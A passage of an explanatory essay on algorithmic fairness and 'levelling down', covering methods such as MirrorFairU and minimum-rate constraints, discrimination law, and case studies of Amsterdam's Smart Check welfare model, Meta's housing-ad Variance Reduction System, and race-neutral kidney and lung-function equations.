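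An organisation that adopts these methods also has to supply the extra favourable outcomes. On average, MirrorFairU raised the overall selection rate by 0.033 and MirrorFair raised it by 0.023. Chen and colleagues call the difference of 0.01 marginal. That comparison suits an organisation that already uses MirrorFair, but one that switches from the original model to MirrorFairU would have to provide the full 0.033, or 33 more favourable outcomes for every 1,000 people. The original models selected 35% of the unprivileged group and 49% of the privileged group on average, so favourable outcomes would increase by roughly 7% to 10%.

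Chen and colleagues point out that predicting that more defendants will not reoffend requires no extra resources. A bank, by contrast, would need more money to make more loans.

With four groups instead of two, they used MirrorFair's decisions only for the two least privileged groups. The overall selection rate rose by 0.081 across the 12 tasks, compared with 0.064 under ordinary MirrorFair. The most privileged group's selection rate was higher than under ordinary MirrorFair in eight tasks and lower in none. The two least privileged groups had the same results as under ordinary MirrorFair, including the drop in Group 3's selection rate in two tasks.

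MirrorFairU's most visible drawback is in the gap measures. Its statistical parity difference was worse than MirrorFair's in 16 of 32 tasks, its average odds difference in 12 and its equal opportunity difference in seven. MirrorFairU is designed to restore the privileged group's selections, and this widens the gap again.

### A minimum rate for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a set rate instead of limiting the gap between groups. The developer decides which rate matters most and sets its lowest acceptable value. Lowering the better-off group's rate does not help satisfy the constraint. If the lender set a minimum true positive rate of 0.70, it would have to approve 280 of the unprivileged group's 400 repayers instead of 240. It could leave its decisions for the privileged group unchanged, because that group's rate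 is already 0.80.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested the idea on the Adult data by trying many combinations of cut-off scores for men and women. They discarded any combination if another was better on both accuracy and the lower of the two groups' selection rates. As they raised the minimum selection rate, women's rate rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. These results come from the training data, so results on new cases would probably be less tidy.

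Mittelstadt and colleagues note that a developer can shrink the gap to any chosen size by setting a suitable minimum rate, but the resulting model is usually less accurate than one trained with a direct limit on the gap. Very high minimums reduce accuracy especially sharply on the Adult data, where more than 75% of people have low incomes and a model that selects nearly everyone is usually wrong.

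The choice of rate determines whether setting a minimum for it gives anyone more favourable outcomes. In another demonstration, Mittelstadt and colleagues raised the lowest true negative rate of any group. This rate is the share of unqualified people, here low earners, whom the model correctly refuses, and it equals 1 minus the false positive rate. Raising it for a group makes the model more accurate for that group's low earners, but fewer of them get the favourable prediction. The researchers call this levelling up, although in lending it would mean refusing some applicants who would otherwise have been approved.

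#### Priority for the worst-off group

Unlike a minimum rate, which stops helping a group once the group reaches it, a rule that gives priority to the worst-off group has no stopping point. The Rawlsian lender that Valdrighi and colleagues modelled has a separate cut-off for each group, so it would lose money by refusing more applicants from the privileged group, without helping the other group. Once the groups are level, the lender can help the worst-off group further only by approving more applicants from both.

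The lender's own loss limits how many applicants this rule approves. If the lender considers only harm to applicants, and refusal is the only such harm, it will approve everyone.

Baumann suggests combining equality with a separate floor for each group, set at the level the group would have without a fairness requirement. This rules out levelling down, but it can also make equality impossible. The table shows what each rule would require of the original lender, with and without a limit of 900 loans. The lender has 1,000 applicants in each group and currently approves 600 in one and 300 in the other.

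| Rule | Approvals without a limit, privileged / unprivileged | Approvals with 900 loans, privileged / unprivileged |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum selection rate of 0.40 | 600 / 400 | 500 / 400 |
| Minimum selection rate of 0.45 | 600 / 450 | 450 / 450 |
| Equal rates, with no group below its original rate | 600 / 600 | Impossible |
| Highest possible rate for the worst-off group | 1,000 / 1,000 | 450 / 450 |

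With only 900 loans available, both minimum rates reduce lending to the privileged group, and the minimum of 0.45 gives the same numbers as the exchange in variant (a).

### The case for equal rates

A minimum true positive rate can leave a large gap between groups. If the lender guarantees only a rate of 0.70, a repayer in the privileged group still has an 80% chance of approval, while an equally reliable repayer in the unprivileged group has a 70% chance. The second person can object to those odds even though they have improved. Equal opportunity is meant to address this complaint.

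Relative position also matters when people compete again later. Suppose a university admits more students from a disadvantaged group but still admits the advantaged group at twice the rate. When employers then choose among graduates, the advantaged group keeps much of its lead. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that lowering the better-off group can be justified when its advantage is unearned and the good is scarce. Their example is American college sport, where men's teams have long had far more money than women's. Most colleges could not afford to fund every team as well as the richest men's teams, so some men's teams would have to receive less.

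This argument is weaker for goods that people don't compete for, such as the detection of cancer.

Another defence of levelling down is that it can force people to deal with an inequality. In Benton County, Oregon, officials stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. Gay and lesbian residents saw this as support for their cause. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a developer similarly making a model worse for the advantaged group, so that no company can sell it until it works for everyone.

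But a gap can be closed without concern for the people it disadvantages. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. This removed the gap in access by leaving both Black and white residents without public pools. The Supreme Court upheld the closures in 1971. Philosophers who want citizens to relate to one another as equals have reason to reject such a result, because it preserves the contempt behind the original inequality.

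Mittelstadt and colleagues think developers can rarely justify levelling down in practice. Most developers do it without noticing, and a classifier has no information about whether the outcomes it distributes are scarce. A developer who wants equal rates for one of these reasons would need to show that the privileged group's loss serves that purpose and that adding places would not serve it as well.

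### Whether the law allows a different rule for each group

MirrorFairU needs a person's group to select which model's output to use, and NaiveBase and the minimum-rate experiments use the group to choose a cut-off. Two applicants whose records differ only in sex or race could therefore get different decisions, which many discrimination laws forbid.

In American law, disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact occurs when an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a group. A classifier that ignores race can still have a disparate impact, but correcting that impact with a separate rule for each race risks disparate treatment. Lima and colleagues think that an algorithm favouring marginalised groups would probably be illegal in the United States, given recent decisions against affirmative action in university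 admissions.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or to use different cut-off scores, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race and sex in any part of a credit transaction. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that the law may restrict group-specific cut-offs in lending.

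Under European Union law, a rule that depends directly on sex or ethnicity can count as direct discrimination even if nobody intended to discriminate, because the law looks at the reasons for a decision. EU law leaves more room than American law for "positive action" (measures that compensate for disadvantage), and Lima and colleagues think the law could permit some algorithms of this kind. But in the *Abrahamsson* case in 2000, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man unless the difference between them was very large. A hiring model with an automatically lower cut-off for women could meet the same objection.

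Courts have been more tolerant of levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that American courts have repeatedly accepted it as a remedy for unequal treatment, but that its status under EU law is more complicated. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), which concerned social security benefits for spouses, the Supreme Court accepted that the government could end an inequality by denying benefits to women instead of extending them to men. Such rulings concern withdrawing a benefit so that everyone is treated alike, and they do not permit a stricter cut-off for the privileged group alone, because that rule would also depend on group membership.

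The belief that one group's gain is another's loss may also affect the law. *Law and the Zero-Sum Game of Discrimination* (2011), a commentary on Norton and Sommers, argues that this belief carries a presumption of intentional discrimination against white people, and that this presumption undermines laws designed to remedy discrimination against historically disadvantaged groups.

Developers can change the training data or the training process and then apply one rule to everyone, so that the decision itself does not use group membership. This may reduce the legal risk, but it removes the guarantee that made MirrorFairU attractive, because a single rule that approves more of the unprivileged group can refuse some members of the privileged group whom the old model approved.

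## Observations of deployed systems and changed formulas

Amsterdam tested a model, Smart Check, that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city corrected the model by changing its training data, then used it on real applicants, applying the same rule to everyone. Meta changed how it delivers housing advertisements, and American doctors have dropped race from formulas for kidney and lung function. The cause of a group's gain or loss is harder to identify in such cases than in an experiment, because the applicants, the prices or the number of places may change at the same time.

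### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check sent the applications it flagged to an investigator rather than rejecting them. The investigator could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and catch more errors.

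The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and number of addresses, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age, but other features can be associated with these. The table shows how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Its figures come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

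| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Being flagged is unwelcome, so the group with lower flagging rates is better off. If not being flagged is treated as the favourable outcome, the selection rate was 65% for Dutch applicants and 47% for non-Dutch applicants, and the true positive rates were 74% and 56%. Only the false discovery rate favoured non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of their flags was wrong.

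These figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigating. Caseworkers used to flag only about 7% of beneficiaries, so the rates may not hold for ordinary applications. The city also admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement.

The city decided to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That share is the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that did not need investigating, which was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the two shares were equal, non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating would therefore be about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as their Dutch counterparts.

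#### The reweighting and the pilot

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training records. Among past applications that had needed investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse for the other applications. This weakened the link between nationality and error in the data, so the model was less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

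The first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag a non-Western applicant as a Western one. After reweighting, the false positive shares were nearly equal. That result does not show which group's share changed, but anyone can check this in the confusion matrices that Lighthouse Reports has published.

The city had not tried to correct any other disparity. Men remained more likely than women to receive a wrongful flag. Full-time parents had also been more likely than other applicants to receive one, and reweighting increased that difference. The city did not notice because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

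When base rates differ between groups, a model that makes mistakes cannot close every gap between them at once. But a more accurate model could shrink several gaps together, and no theorem implies that parents must lose when migrants gain. Lighthouse Reports' description of such trade-offs as unavoidable is therefore too strong.

From June to August 2023, the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time the investigations had consequences. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city stopped the pilot that November.

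The reweighted model had treated Western and non-Western applicants about equally before the launch, so overshooting in the reweighting is probably not the full explanation. The applicants after the launch were new, and far fewer of them needed investigating than in the training data, which probably made the cut-off of 0.56 too low. A low cut-off explains why the model flagged too many people, but not why the extra flags fell more heavily on Dutch applicants.

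Chance may have contributed too. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 137 wrongly flagged women and 112 wrongly flagged men. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise about one time in twelve even if the model's underlying rate of wrongful flags were the same for both groups. The city would have to run both versions of the model on the same pilot applications and investigate everyone either version flagged to isolate the effect of reweighting.

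#### What the audit could not establish

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them and sent back totals for each group. Totals for men, parents and non-Dutch applicants don't show how the model treated migrant mothers, for example, or how many people in each group gained and lost when the city reweighted the data.

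The audit also had to rely on the city's figures, some of which were inconsistent. The city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and its new results for the reweighted model differed from its published bias report by more than rounding would explain. Accounts of the pilot also differ: Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, while Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications. The city could have compared the model with caseworkers on the same people only if a person also reviewed the applications.

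When the pilot ended, the city returned to screening by caseworkers. The city's own measurements had shown that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Ending the pilot may have spared some people an investigation, but it did not give those groups an unbiased process.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta predicts who is likely to respond to an advertisement and uses the prediction to decide who sees it. The audience can be skewed by race or sex even if the advertiser targets everyone. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements and agreed to introduce a Variance Reduction System (VRS). While an advertisement runs, VRS compares the audience so far with a target and raises or lowers Meta's bids for further viewers.

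The target comes from all the advertising that eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. If women received half of those impressions (single showings of any advertisement), they should receive half of this advertisement's impressions. The settlement measures the distance from the target as

$$\text{variance}=\frac12\sum_g\left|\text{target share}_g-\text{delivered share}_g\right|$$

Suppose the target is half men and half women, and an advertisement gets 600 impressions among men and 400 among women. The variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Meta could reduce it to zero with 500 impressions for each sex, with 600 for each, or, by levelling down, with 400 for each. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the settlement's targets do not rule out levelling down.

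Counting impressions instead of people creates another loophole. In an example from Imana and colleagues, 100 men each see an advertisement for a rental home once, and one woman sees it 100 times. If the target is an even split, the variance is zero, although only one woman has seen the advertisement.

The settlement also lets Meta miss the target for some advertisements. Of those with at least 1,000 impressions, 81% must have a variance by race of no more than 10%, and each advertisement counts equally regardless of size. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political advertisements and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. If housing advertisements have a similar spread of sizes, Meta could meet the requirement while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though the researchers do not show that it does.

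#### What happened to cost and reach

To measure the effect of VRS, Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. The two advertisements in each pair had the same content and a budget of $20 for one day, and went to similar audiences drawn from North Carolina voter records. The researchers switched VRS on for one of the two by declaring it a housing advertisement. They did not use real housing advertisements because advertisers must declare those, so both versions would have had VRS.

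VRS reduced variance. In the 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% for every advertisement without VRS and below 10% for every advertisement with it. However, the researchers had to estimate Meta's target, and they did this by averaging the audiences of the VRS advertisements, which makes those advertisements look close to the target almost automatically.

The findings on reach do not depend on this estimate. With VRS on, the advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Most of that rise follows from the drop in reach, because reaching 9.82% fewer people for the same money costs about 11% more per person. The advertiser's budget was fixed but the number of viewers was not, so one group could lose viewers without the other gaining any.

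Imana and colleagues examined how the number of people reached in each group changed in six pairs for the hair product advertisement, which Meta's system tended to show to Black women. In four pairs, VRS reduced the number reached in both of the groups compared, whether by race or by sex. In a fifth, the number fell greatly in one group without a similar rise in the other. These are few cases, the advertisement was not for housing or employment, and the paired audiences may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Still, they show that a system can meet a legal fairness target while fewer people in each group see the advertisement.

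In another 36 experiments, the researchers compared VRS with an alternative that split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black women, Black men, White women and White men. For each race and each sex, the split campaigns reached more people than VRS in the great majority of comparisons, at a lower cost per person.

This is close to a Pareto improvement on VRS. The comparison did not include uncorrected advertisements, so it does not establish that every group did better than it would have with no correction. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, and most advertisers don't know the race of the people they target. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets on advertisers' behalf, since it already estimates users' race from surnames and postcodes to run VRS.

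Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit advertisements, where the settlement's targets do not apply. When the researchers declared the hair advertisement as employment or credit, 55% to 60% of the audience was Black, compared with 60% to 65% without VRS and about 43% to 44% when they declared it as housing. The voluntary version therefore seems much weaker than the housing version, although this test used only one advertisement.

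### Waiting times for donated kidneys

A kidney that goes to one patient cannot go to another. Doctors in the United States use a blood test to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys work. Patients not yet on dialysis start building up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR is 20 or lower, and those who have waited longer get higher priority.

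Two widely used equations for estimating kidney function (eGFR) multiplied the result for Black patients by 1.159 or 1.210, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*. If a non-Black patient had an eGFR of 18 and qualified, a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex got 20.9 or 21.8 and did not.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national transplant rules, prohibited race-based estimates in July 2022. A second policy, from January 2023, required hospitals to review their lists and restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost. Khazanchi and colleagues studied the second policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. HealthDay (2026) reported that 21,119 of the 181,314 candidates in the study got time back, with a median of 1.7 years.

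The researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a rate before and after a policy begins.

| | Black candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 56,344 | 124,970 |
| Change in transplants per 1,000 listings | +5.3 | −0.6 |
| 95% confidence interval | +3.5 to +7.0 | −1.8 to +0.7 |
| Trend afterwards, per month | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The estimate for other candidates is almost certainly −0.6, because the middle of the interval is just below zero. HCPLive and HealthDay both print it as 0.6, without the minus sign.

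#### How small the loss to others would be

If every additional transplant for a Black candidate had come from someone else, the loss would have been spread over a group more than twice as large:

$$5.3\times\frac{56{,}344}{124{,}970}\approx 2.4\text{ transplants per 1,000 listings}$$

The estimated loss of 0.6 is a quarter of that. If we treat each person as one listing, Black candidates gained about 299 transplants and everyone else lost about 75. A loss of 0.6 per 1,000 is about one transplant per 1,700 listings, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

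The study found no significant change for other candidates, but the confidence interval includes a loss of as many as 1.8 transplants per 1,000 listings, or about 225 in all. Every transplant gained by Black candidates could have been one lost by other candidates if both estimates are some way off. For example, if Black candidates gained only 3.5 per 1,000, the matching loss for everyone else would be 1.6 per 1,000, which is inside the interval. The central estimates suggest a smaller loss.

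Black candidates could gain more than others lost because hospitals were performing more transplants overall. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) gives official figures for the two years before and the two years after the first policy began.

| Recipients | Transplants before | Transplants after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13,993 | 16,488 | 28.39% | 30.19% |
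| White | 20,998 | 21,843 | 42.60% | 39.99% |
| Hispanic | 9,695 | 10,903 | 19.67% | 19.96% |
| Asian | 3,621 | 4,144 | 7.35% | 7.59% |
| Everyone | 49,296 | 54,621 | 100% | 100% |

White patients received 845 more transplants than before, but their share fell by 2.6 percentage points. If the shares had stayed the same while the total grew, White patients would have received about 1,420 more than they did and Black patients about 980 fewer. So White patients gained compared with the past but lost compared with an unchanged division of the larger total.

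Moving 21,119 people up the kidney waiting list moved others down, because priority on the list is relative. An official of the American Kidney Fund, quoted in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, says that correcting the injustice did not mean taking from others. That is right about the number of transplants each group received, but not about places on the list.

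The policies do not explain the whole change in shares. White patients' share of new listings fell from 41.70% to 39.34%, almost as much as their share of transplants fell. Black patients' share of new listings rose by only 0.75 points while their share of transplants rose by 1.8 points, which is more consistent with an effect of the policies. Li warns that the two policies overlap in the later period, so these figures cannot separate the effect of the new equation from that of restored waiting time.

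#### Which Black candidates gained

The restored waiting time was distributed unevenly. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients at one hospital who were eligible for restored time. Of these, 109 received between one month and 21 years. Another 104 received none because the hospital lacked the laboratory records to show when they would have qualified. The rest had died, left the list or already received a transplant.

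Patients who saw a kidney specialist early are more likely to have old test results, so the policy was probably least helpful to Black patients with the poorest access to care. Some may even have ended up worse off, because other Black candidates with better records moved ahead of them.

Hospitals also differed in how consistently they applied the policy, according to *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, a statement from Mass General Brigham, one of the institutions behind the study. OPTN updated its requirements in September 2025.

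Transplant rates have since fallen gradually. HCPLive's source attributes the flattening among Black candidates to the policy having been a one-time correction. But the rate for everyone else fell at the same pace, which suggests a shared cause. If both rates keep falling at the same pace, the difference the policy made between them will remain.

Researchers can track that difference only if they know patients' race. In a news report on the study, Lapid writes that the researchers are concerned about efforts to stop recording race and ethnicity in the US Renal Data System, a national database on kidney disease.

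### Lung-function equations without race

Doctors test lung function by measuring how much air a person can blow out and how fast, then comparing the result with the normal range for people of the same age, sex and height. The standard equations for calculating that range, from 2012, also used race. They set a lower normal range for Black people because healthy Black people in the reference data had lower measurements than healthy white people. The same result could count as normal for a Black patient and as impaired for a white one. New equations published in 2022 leave race out.

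In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023) applied both sets of equations to old test results from 8,431 patients at one medical centre, so they could count how many patients' results changed in each direction.

| | Black patients (2,722) | White patients (5,709) |
|---|---|---|
| Newly classed as having restricted lungs | 291 | 0 |
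| No longer classed as having restricted lungs | 0 | 259 |
| Moved to a more severe grade | 621 | 10 |
| Moved to a less severe grade | 7 | 1,100 |

The share classed as having restricted lungs rose from 26.8% to 37.5% among Black patients and fell from 22.6% to 18.0% among white patients. Hardly anyone's classification changed in the opposite direction to their group's, so the net change in each group is close to the number of people affected.

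#### A diagnosis that both helps and harms

Whether a group gains from more diagnoses depends on how other people use them. A diagnosis can bring treatment or a disability payment, but it can also disqualify someone from a job. Madhusoodanan's *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* describes a 2024 study by James Diao and colleagues that tried to forecast these effects across the United States.

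Disability payments for lung conditions were projected to rise by $1.10 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by $0.52 billion for white veterans. About 216,000 Black veterans would gain an average of roughly $5,100 each, and about 150,000 white veterans would lose roughly $3,500 each. This is only loosely an exchange, because the total gain is about twice the total loss and the government would have to fund the difference.

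The same change in diagnosis has the opposite effect for firefighters, because fire departments can reject applicants with poor lung function. Under the new equations, about 754,000 Black adults could lose their eligibility and 1.27 million white adults could gain it. Many of these people would never apply, so far fewer would lose or gain a job. The rate of diagnosis in each group is not enough to tell which group benefited.

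In the study, the two sets of equations were about equally good at ranking people by their risk of outcomes such as breathing problems, hospital admission and death, so accuracy does not determine which to use. Their scores on a measure closely related to AUROC never differed by more than about 0.01. At the usual cut-off for impairment, though, the new equations generally produced more true and false positives among Black people, and fewer of both among white and Hispanic people.

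It is also unclear how many of the new diagnoses are correct. Moffett and colleagues argue that the old equations hid real impairment in Black patients. If poor air or poor medical care had already damaged the lungs of some of the "healthy" Black people in the reference data, the old normal range was too low. But some of the new diagnoses may be false positives, and some white patients who lost a diagnosis may be ill.

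#### From projection to practice

The payment figures are a forecast that Diao and colleagues made by applying the equations to a national health survey and assuming that everyone would adopt them. Madhusoodanan reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs questioned the estimates and expected a smaller effect. The study's ranges are also wide, from $0.58 billion to $1.61 billion for the gain and from $0.13 billion to $0.92 billion for the loss.

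*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have stopped using race-based tools. But the professional societies that endorse the new lung equations cannot require anyone to use them. Some hospitals may lack the money for new machines and would have to recalculate each result by hand.

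A veteran's payment does not automatically change when a hospital changes its equation, because the Department of Veterans Affairs sets its own procedures. To find out who gained and lost, the department would need to compare payments by race before and after those procedures change, and count the veterans in each group whose payments rose or fell.
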